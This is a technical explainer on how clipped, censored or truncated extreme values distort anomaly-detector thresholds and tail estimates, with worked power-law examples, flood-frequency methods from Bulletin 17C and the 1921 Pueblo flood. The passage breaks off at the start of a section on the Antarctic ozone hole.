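# Calibrating anomaly detectors when the most extreme events are clipped or go unrecorded

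## How lost extremes distort a detector

An anomaly detector picks unusual events out of a stream of ordinary ones and raises an alarm for them. Engineers run such detectors on spacecraft telemetry, seismometer readings and photographs of factory parts, and AI companies run them on the text that their systems produce. Most detectors reduce each event to a single number, the score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a fixed value, the threshold. People usually choose the threshold using past records, which often lack their largest values. An instrument may have reached the end of its scale, a quality filter may have thrown the values out as errors, or nobody may have recorded them. A threshold based on such records suits milder conditions than those the detector has to work in.

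The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off the detector, and recall is the share of dangerous events that do. When high scores signal danger, as is more common, raising the threshold lowers both rates, so reducing false alarms means missing more dangerous events. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a similar pair of measures for a monitor that scores the text a large language model generates, step by step. The "false alarm risk" is the probability that the alarm sounds at any step of a safe sequence. The "missed detection risk" is the probability that no alarm sounds during an unsafe sequence, which equals one minus recall. In that monitor, low scores signal danger, so raising the threshold produces more alarms.

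A detector that ranks anomalies well can still miss many of them, because recall also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) tested three detectors on images of real production defects. On one type of image, one detector ranked defective items above sound ones about 97% of the time. With a threshold aimed at a false alarm rate of at most 10%, its average recall on small point defects was 70.7%. Recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% across three splits of the data, while the ranking hardly changed.

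"Calibration" has two meanings here. Threshold calibration sets the threshold so that the detector has a stated false alarm rate, such as flagging one in a thousand harmless events. Score calibration adjusts the scores to match real frequencies, so that about 30% of events with a score of 0.3 turn out to be dangerous. Lost records can ruin one without affecting the other, because threshold calibration requires the correct distribution of harmless scores, while score calibration requires the correct mix of harmless and dangerous events at each input.

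### Clipped, censored and truncated records

Every instrument, scale or test has a ceiling, the largest value it can report. Suppose a post office scale has a ceiling of 30 kg and a customer brings a 45 kg parcel. If the clerk copies the displayed "30.0" into the ledger, the entry is clipped, because it records the ceiling in place of a higher true value. If the clerk writes "over 30", the entry is censored, meaning it stays in the data with a note that the true value is above a known level. If the clerk turns heavy parcels away and writes nothing, the ledger is truncated, and it contains neither those parcels nor a count of them.

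A censored record shows how many large events occurred and gives a lower bound for each. A clipped record gives the same information if the reader knows the ceiling and can rule out genuine readings of exactly 30.0. A truncated record doesn't even show how many large events occurred. Analysts sometimes turn clipped records into truncated ones by deleting readings at the ceiling that they assume are faulty.

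*Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017) lists earthquakes, forest fires and floods as cases where the largest events can be the hardest to measure. Truncation also happens without any instrument. In the paper's insurance example, a reinsurance company may cover the biggest claims, so they never enter the insurer's own file.

### Setting a threshold

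The simplest way to set the threshold is to use an empirical quantile. The analyst collects scores from events known to be harmless, sorts them, and sets the threshold so that the desired share of them exceeds it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require a lot of data.

Put the threshold at the largest of *m* harmless scores. The true false alarm rate can exceed 1% only if all *m* scores happened to fall below the level that marks off the top 1% of harmless events. One score falls below that level with probability 0.99, and *m* independent scores all do so with probability 0.99^m. For 95% confidence this probability must not exceed 0.05. At 298 scores it is 0.05004, and at 299 it is 0.0495. The analyst therefore needs 299 independent harmless scores before their maximum bounds a 1% false alarm rate with 95% confidence. In general, for a target rate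 *a* and an accepted chance of failure *d*,

m ≥ ln d / ln(1 − a).

A 0.1% target requires 2,995 scores. Deng had 150 per split, and with that many, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 77.85% confidence of meeting a 1% target.

When the sample is larger than the minimum, the threshold can be slightly lower in the ranking. For a 10% target, Deng used the ninth largest of the 150 scores. A plain 10% quantile would be near the fifteenth, which leaves no margin for an unlucky sample. The average false alarm rate on the production images was then between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second collection, of magnetic tiles, one run in six reached 12.3%. This is consistent with the method, which guarantees only that the threshold will keep the false alarm rate within the target for at least 95% of calibration samples.

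The guarantee also requires the harmless scores to be independent draws from the same population that the detector will later score, and this condition matters more here than the sample size. If a filter has removed the top 2% of harmless events from the archive, at least 2% of future harmless events will score above the largest remaining score, however many scores the archive contains.

Peaks over threshold is the usual alternative when the target rate is too small for the data. The analyst picks a high level *u*, fits a distribution only to the values above it, and extrapolates. These values form the tail, the part of the distribution that holds its rarest and largest values. Extreme value theory supplies the distribution to fit: under broad conditions, and for a high enough *u*, the values above *u* approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution,

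P(S > t, given S > u) = (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of larger values falls as a power of their size, with exponent 1/ξ. This exponent is called the tail index, and a larger index means a thinner tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(t − u)/σ), an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at u − σ/ξ, and the fitted probability of anything larger is zero.

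To get a threshold *T* with false alarm rate *a*, the analyst multiplies the formula by *p*, the share of all harmless scores that exceed *u*, sets the product equal to *a*, and solves for *t*:

T = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/a)^ξ − 1).

Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, use this equation in a detector that they retrain every month. They set *u* at the 98th percentile of the scores, aim for a rate of 1%, and use the empirical quantile instead when fewer than 30 scores exceed *u*. Before each training cycle, the pipeline filters out outliers to keep them from distorting the patterns the model learns. This is reasonable for training, but if the scores that set the threshold came from the same filtered month, the tail would be fitted to truncated data.

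Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared the target and achieved rates of such thresholds on seven public data sets. At a target of 1%, five data sets had rates between 0.96% and 1.14%, and the two with the most measured variables had rates of 1.78% and 4.13%. At a target of 0.1%, the rates ranged from 0.01% to 1.21%, or up to twelve times the target. Asadi points out that a raw quantile of *N* scores has no support for rates below one in *N*, and that peaks over threshold can in principle reach lower rates, but did not test it there. Alcarria and colleagues describe their 1% as a target with no guarantee. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, call such a threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

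### A tail fitted from a recorder that stops at 10

The distortion that a ceiling causes in the extrapolation is easiest to see when the true distribution is known. Suppose the probability that an event exceeds *x* is x^(−2) for *x* ≥ 1, so the tail index is exactly 2. One event in 25 exceeds 5, one in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The recorder has a ceiling of 10, and the analyst fits the tail above 5. A quarter of the events above 5 also exceed 10, so the recorder doesn't capture their true sizes.

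The analyst fits a pure power law, P(X > x, given X > 5) = (5/x)^α, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α and σ = 5/α. As *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) sets out, the maximum likelihood estimate of α, known as Hill's estimator, is simple to compute. It is the reciprocal of the average of ln(x/5) over all events above 5. In this example the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, so a complete and very long record would give 1/0.5 = 2, the correct value of α. Because the power law is exact and the record is long, any error comes from the ceiling alone.

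Now let the analyst treat the clipped values as exact. Each event beyond the ceiling enters as 10 and contributes ln(10/5) = 0.693, whatever its true size. The average of the logarithms becomes

(1 − e^(−2 × 0.693)) / 2 = (1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375,

and the tail index comes out as 1/0.375 = 2.67. The share of events above 5 is still right, at 0.04, because the clipped events still count as events above 5. The estimated chance of an event above 100 is 0.04 × (5/100)^2.67, or about 0.0000136. The true chance is 0.0001, so the estimate is 7.4 times too low.

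An analyst who distrusts readings at the ceiling might delete them. The clipped quarter of the events contributed 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.173 to the average of 0.375. Dividing the remaining 0.202 by the three quarters of events that are left gives a new average of 0.202/0.75 = 0.269 and an index of 3.72. The share above 5 also falls, to 0.03/0.99 = 0.0303, because 3% of all events lie between 5 and 10 and the record holds only 99% of events. The estimated chance of an event above 100 is then 0.0303 × (5/100)^3.72, or about 0.00000044, which is 227 times too low.

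| Treatment of events above 10 | Average of ln(x/5) | Tail index | Share above 5 | Estimated chance of exceeding 100 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sizes known | 0.500 | 2.00 | 4.00% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Clipped values taken as exact | 0.375 | 2.67 | 4.00% | 1 in 73,700 | 7.4 |
| Clipped values deleted | 0.269 | 3.72 | 3.03% | 1 in 2.27 million | 227 |

Deleting the clipped events does about thirty times more damage than keeping them, because it discards their count, the only thing the recorder got right about them. Hydrologists use a corrected likelihood for old floods, and the same method, with each clipped event entered as "more than 10", would bring the index back to 2.

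A theorem of Zou and colleagues gives an independent check on the deleted case. When *r* extreme values are missing for each one that remains in the fit, the average of the logarithms is multiplied by 1 − r × ln(1 + 1/r). Here one event is missing for every three that remain, so *r* is 1/3 and the factor is 1 − (ln 4)/3 = 0.538. Half of that is 0.269, which matches the earlier result. *Layered Hill estimator for extreme data in clusters* (2024) also finds that missing extremes make the tail look thinner than it is.

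The error also makes thresholds too low. If the events are harmless and the operator wants one false alarm in 10,000, the right threshold is 100, but the fit to clipped values gives 47 and the fit after deletion gives 23. If the operator later installs an instrument with a wider range and keeps the old threshold, the false alarm rate will be about 4.5 times the target with a threshold of 47 and 18.5 times the target with a threshold of 23. The error is more dangerous if the sizes describe floods or earthquakes, because a planner who wants protection against the 1-in-10,000 event will prepare for a size of 47 or 23 instead of 100.

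Both fits assumed a power law, so they allowed for larger events. A generalized Pareto fit with a free shape can rule them out. When a quarter of the tail values are exactly 10, maximum likelihood gives a uniform distribution from 5 to 10, so the estimated chance of an event above 100 is zero. This distribution has a shape of −1, the lowest value analysts normally allow, because the likelihood has no maximum if the shape can go lower.

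*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports this problem in real scores. Zhou had four language models each complete 30,000 prompts and scored the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that rates the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1. Scores for clearly toxic texts cluster just under 1. For the model Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the top 1% were above 0.9, and a fit to that top 1% gave a shape of −1.01. Zhou also sketches a proof that when some of the probability is concentrated at the ceiling, the estimated shape tends to −1 as the starting level of the fit approaches the ceiling. Yet a fit to the top 5% of the same model's scores gave a shape of 1.21, which indicates an extremely heavy tail. A goodness-of-fit test rejected that fit, which offers some protection against being misled by it.

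Zhou then replaced each score *s* with ln(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the scores crowded near 1. Refitted to the top 1%, all four models had shapes between −0.18 and 0.00, meaning light tails, and passed the test. This works only because Detoxify's scores still differ slightly near 1. Scores recorded as exactly 1 all become infinite, so the transformation can't separate them.

An analyst can sometimes tell from the record that extremes are missing. Zou and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a power law and plotted Hill's estimate of the tail index against the number of top values used. The complete sample gave a jagged curve with a level stretch. After they removed the 100 largest values, the curve became smooth and rose throughout. Follower counts for 76 million users of the social network Google+ in October 2012 gave the same smooth rise, and the researchers suspected that some of the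 most-followed accounts were missing from the data. Their method uses the shape of the curve to estimate both the number of missing values and the tail index.

Such estimates assume that the tail would otherwise follow a power law, but a tail can also end for a natural reason. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues, 2014) starts from quantities that have a real upper bound. It notes that in practice one does not always know whether a distribution is truncated, and it offers a plot to help decide. However, a plot of the recorded values alone cannot show whether the limit is natural or comes from the recorder.

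A firmer check is the artificial clipping test, in which the analyst clips events whose true size is known, applies the correction, and compares the result with the true sizes. Zou and colleagues suggest a version in which the analyst deletes known extremes and observes how the estimated index changes. The test shows whether a correction works on events of the known sizes, but it provides only indirect evidence for events larger than any on record.

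### Ties at the ceiling

A ceiling also harms a detector that doesn't extrapolate. Suppose an alarm sounds when a score exceeds a threshold, 0.8% of harmless scores sit exactly at the ceiling, and the operator wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the threshold is at the ceiling, the alarm never sounds, because no score can exceed it. If the threshold is any lower, every score at the ceiling sets off the alarm, so the false alarm rate is at least 0.8%. With a million harmless events a day, an operator who can handle 1,000 false alarms must choose between at least 8,000 and an alarm that never sounds.

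The quantile method can disable the detector without any warning, because its guarantee on the false alarm rate still holds. Deng proves that this guarantee survives ties, provided the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. A 0.1% target requires 2,995 harmless scores, and about 24 of them would lie at the ceiling. The method then sets the threshold at the ceiling, which no score can exceed, so the false alarm rate stays under 0.1% only because the detector never raises an alarm. Peaks over threshold can also disable the detector. In the worked example, the fitted thresholds of 47 and 23 are both above 10, the highest value the recorder can report.

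An operator can reach the 0.1% target by sounding the alarm for a random one in eight of the tied scores. But the detector then catches only an eighth of the dangerous events at the ceiling, where the most extreme ones are most likely to be. Doing better requires another measurement that separates the tied events.

Near-ties are almost as awkward as exact ties. Three Mistral-Nemo completions that Zhou prints have toxicity scores between 0.9951 and 0.9978. One is a violent threat in a piece of fiction, another is a sports fan's rant, and the third is a quoted quarrel. A threshold in that range would separate them by differences in the third decimal place, which may have little to do with how harmful the texts are.

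### When dangerous cases go missing more often than harmless ones

Many detectors are classifiers trained on past cases labeled "dangerous" or "harmless". The score estimates the probability that an event is dangerous, given what the detector measures about it. How lost extremes affect this score depends on which cases were included in the training data.

Suppose 1,000 events share the same input *x*, and 200 are dangerous and 800 harmless. The odds of danger are 1 to 4. If the file keeps 10% of the dangerous events and 90% of the harmless ones, it contains 20 dangerous and 720 harmless events, so the odds in the file are 1 to 36. A classifier trained perfectly on this file will output a 2.7% probability of danger when the true probability is 20%.

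The general rule follows in the same way. Let *q* be the true probability of danger at *x*, and let *k₁* and *k₀* be the probabilities that a dangerous and a harmless case with input *x* stay in the file. Out of *n* events the file keeps n × q × k₁ dangerous and n × (1 − q) × k₀ harmless ones. Dividing the one by the other gives

odds in the file at x = true odds at x × (k₁/k₀).

Selective loss multiplies the odds of danger by k₁/k₀, where k₁ and k₀ are the probabilities that a dangerous case and an ordinary case are retained. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives this rule in logarithms, where the multiplication becomes a shift by ln(k₁/k₀). The method saves computing time when one class is very common, because an analyst can discard most of that class, train on the remaining data and then subtract the shift. The analyst can calculate the shift because they chose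 the retention probabilities. When extremes go missing by accident, these probabilities are unknown and can't be worked out from the file. A file with 20 dangerous cases among 740 looks the same whether another 180 dangerous cases were lost or never occurred.

If the ratio is the same at every input, the harm is limited. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that in logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the intercept, such a loss changes only the intercept. The detector still ranks events in the right order. A threshold taken from a quantile of harmless scores also remains valid, since the surviving harmless cases are a fair sample. However, rules stated as probabilities fail. A detector set to raise the alarm above a 10% chance of danger would miss the events in the example, whose true chance is 20%.

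Losses of extremes are rarely uniform across inputs, because the most severe cases are often the most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose a moderate input has true odds of 1 to 4 of being an anomaly, with no selective loss. An extreme input has true odds of 4 to 1, but its anomalies are recorded at one-twentieth the rate of its normal cases. In the recorded data, the extreme input's odds fall to 1 to 5, so a detector trained on that data ranks it below the moderate input. Shifting the intercept or changing the threshold cannot restore the correct order.

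Even when the ratio is constant and known, the correction depends on the model having the right form. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression includes only one effect for oatmeal. The regression estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even after the intercept is corrected. The estimates differ because the resampling gave more weight to people without a family history, and correcting the intercept doesn't undo that.

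Selection can also inflate a detector's measured recall, an error known as verification bias. In many organisations, staff examine only the cases the detector flagged. If 100 dangerous events occur and the detector flags 60, the records of confirmed dangerous events contain only those 60. Recall computed from these records is 100%, although the true figure is 60%.

Loss that depends only on the input doesn't change the odds of danger at the inputs that are still recorded. For example, a recorder that fails above 10 loses harmless and dangerous events alike. At each recorded input, *k₁* equals *k₀*, so the odds in the file are the true odds, and scores calibrated on the file are correct in that range. The threshold may still be wrong, because the false alarm rate is an average over all harmless events and the file is missing the large ones. The file also has no cases above 10, so a logistic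 regression estimates the probability of danger at an input of 50 by extending the straight line it fitted to inputs below 10. That estimate may be far too high or far too low, and the file has no data to check it against.

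## Flood records: fitting peaks known only to exceed a level

A stream gauge records the height of a river. Hydrologists convert the height into a discharge, the volume of water passing each second, using a curve fitted to directly measured flows. A very large flood can rise past the top of that curve or wash the gauge away, often leaving evidence that only bounds the discharge. A high-water mark on a building may show that the flood exceeded a certain discharge, and an old river terrace that the water never reached may give a discharge that no flood has exceeded. These floods matter most to engineers, who often design for the "1% flood", the discharge that the river's annual peak has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year.

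*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), which hydrologists call Bulletin 17C, sets out the method that US federal agencies use to estimate flood frequency. The previous edition, Bulletin 17B, made inefficient use of floods that predate the gauges. Much of the revision deals with how to include a peak that is only partly known without inventing a value or dropping the year.

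### Flow intervals and perception thresholds

For each year, the analyst enters two pairs of numbers. One pair, the flow interval, gives a lower and an upper limit for that year's peak. If a gauge measured the peak, the two limits are equal. If the only evidence is that the flood exceeded a certain discharge, the interval runs from that discharge to infinity. If nobody measured the peak, but residents would have reported any flood above 40,000 cubic feet per second (ft³/s; about 1,130 m³/s) and reported none, the interval is 0 to 40,000 ft³/s. The analyst enters peaks with ordinary measurement errors of 5 to 25% as exact values.

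The perception threshold for a given year is the range of discharges that would have been recorded if they had occurred. For a working gauge, it usually runs from zero to infinity. For a year before the gauge existed, it might start at the smallest flood that a newspaper or railway company would have noted. It must not depend on the flood that actually occurred. The flow intervals determine the fitted distribution, and the perception thresholds are needed to calculate its confidence limits.

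An analyst who has no information about a year sets both ends of the threshold to infinity, so the year contributes nothing to the fit. Omitting the year this way is harmless if the gauge closed for lack of money, but if a flood destroyed the gauge, it removes the kind of year the analysis is about and truncates the record. England and colleagues therefore separate "broken" records, with gaps unrelated to flood size, from "incomplete" ones, where some peaks were too high or too low to record. They expect the analyst to find an estimate or an interval for a missing high peak. The US Geological Survey's database has a code for a discharge greater than the stated value.

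The bulletin also requires analysts to keep every extraordinary flood. Plum Creek in Colorado peaked at 154,000 ft³/s in June 1965, and the second-largest peak in the gauge record was 4,430 ft³/s. An automatic outlier filter would probably delete the larger value. Geological evidence suggests that the 1965 flood may be the largest in over 900 years, so it is better to keep the value and lengthen the period it represents.

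Analysts deliberately censor very small peaks, treating them as known only to fall below a level. The fit uses logarithms, and a nearly dry year has such a low logarithm that it can tilt the whole curve and change the estimate for the largest floods. A statistical test identifies which peaks to censor. On Orestimba Creek in California, 30 of the 82 annual peaks were below 782 ft³/s, including 12 that were zero. The fit treats all 30 as "between 0 and 782", so it uses their number but not their individual sizes.

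### The Expected Moments Algorithm

The bulletin's standard distribution is the log-Pearson type III. If *x* is the base-10 logarithm of a peak, its density is

f(x) = ((x − τ)/β)^(κ−1) × exp(−(x − τ)/β) / (|β| Γ(κ)),

where τ sets the location, β the scale and κ the shape, and Γ is the gamma function. Three summary numbers determine these parameters: the mean μ of the logarithms, their standard deviation σ, and their skewness γ, which is positive when the upper tail is the longer one. With positive skewness, the probability of very large discharges falls roughly as a power of their size. With negative skewness, the distribution has an upper limit.

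If every peak has a measured value, the analyst computes μ, σ and γ directly. With intervals in the record, the Expected Moments Algorithm finds them by repetition:

1. Compute the three numbers from the measured peaks alone, as if they were the complete sample.
2. Convert them into parameters: κ = 4/γ², β = σγ/2 and τ = μ − κβ.
3. For each year with an interval, use the current distribution to work out the average value of *x* within that interval, and the average squared and cubed distance from μ.
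4. Recompute μ, σ and γ over all years, with measured values where they exist and these averages elsewhere. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

The new mean, for example, is

μ = (1/n) × (sum of measured x + sum of E[x | lower < x < upper]).

Step 3 averages the squares and cubes separately because using a single typical value for each unmeasured flood would make the floods look less varied than they are. A few extreme years can greatly change the skewness of a short record, so analysts usually combine the station's skewness with a regional value from other rivers, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two.

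The same procedure repairs the earlier example, in which the true tail index is 2 and a recorder clips event sizes at 10. A power law needs only one summary number, the average *m* of ln(x/5) over events above 5. Three quarters of these events have measured sizes, and their average is 0.269. For an event above 10, a power law with average *m* implies an expected logarithm of ln 2 + m, or 0.693 + m. Each repetition therefore gives

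new m = 0.75 × 0.269 + 0.25 × (0.693 + m) = 0.375 + 0.25m.

*m* rises from 0.269 to 0.442, 0.486 and 0.496, and settles at 0.5. The tail index, 1/*m*, falls from 3.72 to 2.26, 2.06 and 2.01, and settles at 2.

### The 1921 flood at Pueblo

England and colleagues include the Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, among their worked examples. They enter its largest flood, in June 1921, as an interval from 80,000 to 103,000 ft³/s. They also use intervals for three older floods: 41,000 to 60,000 in 1864, 20,000 to 25,000 in 1893, and 35,000 to 40,000 in 1894. The other 81 peaks, from 1895 to 1976, have exact values, and the highest is 30,000.

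The fit also uses years without a measured peak. Historical sources set a threshold of 40,000 ft³/s for 1859 to 1892. Soil pits and radiocarbon dates suggest that no flood exceeded about 150,000 from 1165 to 1858, and reservoir records show none above 20,000 from 1977 to 2004. The fit to the full 840 years gives an estimated 1% flood of 39,800 ft³/s, with 95% confidence limits of 29,500 and 56,800.

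The bulletin doesn't repeat the fit without the bounded peaks, but its tables allow a simple version of the comparison. The logarithms of the 81 exact peaks alone have a mean (μ) of 3.868, a standard deviation (σ) of 0.213 and a skewness of 0.13. The 1% flood is 10^(μ + Kσ), where *K* is a tabulated factor that grows with skewness. *K* is 2.42 for these peaks, which gives a 1% flood of about 24,000 ft³/s. Adding the 1921 flood at its lower limit of 80,000 ft³/s raises the skewness to 0.94 and the 1% flood to about 40,000 ft³/s.

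| Data in the fit | Estimated 1% flood (ft³/s) |
|---|---|
| 81 exact peaks, 1921 left out | about 24,000 |
| Same peaks, 1921 entered as 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Same peaks, 1921 entered as 103,000 | about 45,000 |
| All intervals and thresholds, 1165–2004 | 39,800 |

Uncertainty about the size of the 1921 flood changes the estimate by about 5,000 ft³/s, while leaving the flood out lowers it by at least 15,000 ft³/s. A rough bound on a peak is therefore much more useful than no entry. The second and fourth rows match closely partly by luck, because the full analysis adds both three more large floods, which raise the estimate, and centuries without an enormous one, which lower it.

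Leaving out the 1921 flood also makes a repeat look almost impossible. The fit to the 81 exact peaks gives a flood above 80,000 ft³/s an annual chance of roughly 1 in 200,000. The bulletin's full fit gives the 1921 flood about 1 in 1,600, and a simple ranking of the floods gives 1 in 270. England and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curve passes below their largest flood, and attribute this to the long geological record.

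### Censored and truncated likelihoods

The Expected Moments Algorithm, as the bulletin applies it, serves one distribution. A more general approach is maximum likelihood, in which the analyst chooses the parameters θ that make the recorded data most probable. A measured event contributes its density, f(x; θ). An event clipped at a ceiling *c* contributes its survival probability, S(c; θ), the probability that an event exceeds *c*. With *k* clipped events, the censored likelihood is

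L(θ) = [product of f(xᵢ; θ) over measured events] × S(c; θ)^k.

A flood with an interval from *a* to *b* would contribute S(a; θ) − S(b; θ).

In the running example, the probability that an event above 5 also exceeds 10 is (5/10)^α. Maximizing the likelihood gives

α = (number of measured events) / (sum of ln(x/5) over all events, with clipped events entered as 10).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the number of events above 5 gives 0.75/0.375 = 2, the true index. The naive fit had the right denominator, but its numerator was 1 instead of 0.75 because it counted the clipped events as measured.

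Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou (2008), in *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*, apply this correction to a range of tail estimators. They divide the usual estimate of 1/α by the share of the top values that are uncensored, which here gives 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. Their theory is for random censoring, where each event has its own censoring level, independent of its size. This could describe an insurance file in which each policy has a different payment limit. Some very large events may then still have exact values. With a single fixed ceiling, no event above the ceiling has an exact value, so the analyst can't keep raising the starting level to check the fit. At a starting level of 10, the share of measured events is zero and the formula fails.

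If the recorder dropped the large events without counting them, there is no *k* to enter. The analyst instead divides the density of each surviving event by the probability that an event gets recorded at all. For a ceiling at *c*, this probability is F(c; θ) = 1 − S(c; θ), and the truncated likelihood is

L(θ) = product of f(xᵢ; θ) / F(c; θ) over the surviving events.

For a power law above 5 with a ceiling of 10, maximizing this likelihood means solving

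average of ln(x/5) among survivors = 1/α − ln 2/(2^α − 1).

The average in the truncated file was 0.269. At α = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.693/3 = 0.269, so this fit also recovers the true index. The fit can correct the share of events above 5, which is 3.03% in the file. Under a power law with index 2, a quarter of the events above 5 are missing, and adding them back raises the share to 4%.

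Both fits are right on average in a long record, but the truncated one is much less precise. Suppose 400 events exceed 5, and 300 of them are at or below 10. The standard error of the censored estimate is α/√300, or 0.115. For the truncated estimate, it is 1/√(300 × 0.0365), or 0.302, where 0.0365 is the variance of ln(x/5) among the 300 events. The censored fit uses the fact that 100 of the 400 events exceeded 10, which is direct evidence of how fast the tail falls. The truncated fit relies only on how the other 300 are spread between 5 and 10, and over such a short range, tails with indices of 1.5 and 2.5 look much alike.

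| Fit to 400 events above 5 | Standard error of the index | 95% range for the index | Implied chance that an event above 5 exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 0.115 | 1.77 to 2.23 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 790 |
| Truncated | 0.302 | 1.41 to 2.59 | 1 in 68 to 1 in 2,400 |

The true chance in the last column is 1 in 400. The truncated fit would need almost seven times as many events to match the precision of the censored fit. With few data, the truncated fit can fail because its equation has a positive solution only if the survivors' average is below (ln 2)/2, or 0.347. With 20 survivors, roughly one sample in 30 would not meet this condition.

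The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the ceiling. *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska, 2006) derives the fit for an unknown ceiling and estimates the ceiling as the largest surviving value. It also gives a test of whether a power-law sample is truncated. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2016) extends the estimator to tails that only approximately follow a power law.

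### Tobit regression

Often the analyst wants to predict a clipped quantity from something else, such as a river's peak from the rainfall upstream. Fitting an ordinary regression line to the clipped values usually makes the line too flat, because the ceiling pulls down the highest peaks, which tend to follow the heaviest rain. Tobit regression, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958 for household spending, puts the censored likelihood into a regression. It assumes that the true value is a + bz plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, where *z* is the predictor. A measured value *y* contributes

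φ((y − a − bz)/σ)/σ,

and a value clipped at *c* contributes

Φ((a + bz − c)/σ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

With complete data, least squares estimates the average correctly even if the errors are not normal. Tobit may not, because it uses the normal curve to estimate how far above the ceiling the clipped values lie. In the running example, the logarithms are exponential with a true mean of 0.5 before clipping. A Tobit fit to the clipped logarithms, with no predictor, gives a mean of 0.419 and a standard deviation of 0.316. The estimated chance that an event above 5 exceeds 100 is then practically zero instead of 1 in 400. The analyst could notice the problem here, because the fitted curve puts 19% of events above the ceiling and the record has 25% there.

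Tobit estimates can also go wrong if the spread of the errors changes with the predictor. James Powell's 1984 method, censored least absolute deviations, avoids both assumptions by estimating the median instead of the mean. The median doesn't depend on how far above the ceiling the clipped values lie, as long as fewer than half of the values at a given input are clipped. For the same reason, the method can't show how large the clipped events were.

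### Why the data cannot check the tail

The corrected fits recovered the right answer because the power law that held below 10 also held above it. Nothing in the clipped record supports that assumption, as a comparison of two distributions shows. Let distribution A be the example's power law, P(X > x) = x^(−2). Let distribution B be identical up to 10, and above 10 let

P(X > x) = 0.01 × exp(−(x − 10)/5).

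The two densities are equal at 10, so B's density does not jump there. A and B give a reading the same chance of exceeding any level below 10 and the same 0.01 chance of being clipped. Every possible record, of any length, therefore has the same probability under both, and no test or estimator that uses only the record can distinguish them. But an event above 100 has a chance of 1 in 10,000 under A and about 1 in 6.6 billion under B. The censored fit gives an index of 2 in both cases, so under B it overestimates that chance by a factor of more than 600,000.

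A truncated record doesn't even determine what share of events is missing. Suppose distribution C has no events above 10, and its probabilities below 10 are those of A divided by 0.99. A recorder that drops everything above 10 produces the same data under A and C. The truncated fit would estimate that 1% of events are missing, which is correct only under A.

The Arkansas River at Pueblo shows such a change of shape, with a frequency curve that becomes much steeper above about 10,000 ft³/s. Snowmelt causes most of the smaller floods, while heavy rain causes most of those above that flow. A gauge that stopped at 10,000 ft³/s would have recorded mainly snowmelt floods, and a censored fit would have extended their pattern to the larger floods, which rain mostly causes. England and colleagues advise analysts to treat floods with distinct causes separately when they can identify them. They also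 warn that estimates become less accurate for events rarer than the record covers, partly because larger floods may involve different physical processes.

The choice of distribution can impose a maximum flood. A log-Pearson distribution with negative skewness has an upper bound of 10^τ. The fit for Orestimba Creek has a skewness of −0.93, and the bulletin's estimates put its upper bound at about 31,000 ft³/s. The upper confidence limit for the flood with a 1-in-500 annual chance is 41,610 ft³/s, well above that bound. The algorithm requires only that the bound exceed the largest flood on record, which was 12,000 ft³/s.

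Better evidence about the tail has to come from outside the clipped readings. The high-water marks and radiocarbon dates at Pueblo provide it by putting upper and lower limits on floods that no gauge recorded. A regional skewness also helps, provided the other rivers have had larger floods and respond to them similarly.

Recent theory on truncated samples also assumes the shape of the distribution. Daskalakis, Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, prove that an algorithm can estimate the mean and covariance of a multivariate normal distribution to any desired accuracy in practical computing time. The algorithm must be able to check whether any point would have been recorded, and the recorded region must hold a non-negligible share of the probability. They also prove that without such a check, no useful estimate is possible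 in general. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, relax the need for this check when the recorded region has a sufficiently simple boundary, but more complicated boundaries require more samples. Both guarantees assume data that are normal before truncation, so they don't help an analyst choose between A and B.

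## The Antarctic ozone hole: low readings flagged as errors

A satellite instrument measured the light over Antarctica correctly, but the software that converted the light measurements into ozone amounts marked the lowest values as unusable. These values were lost in processing, whereas a flood can destroy the gauge that should measure it.

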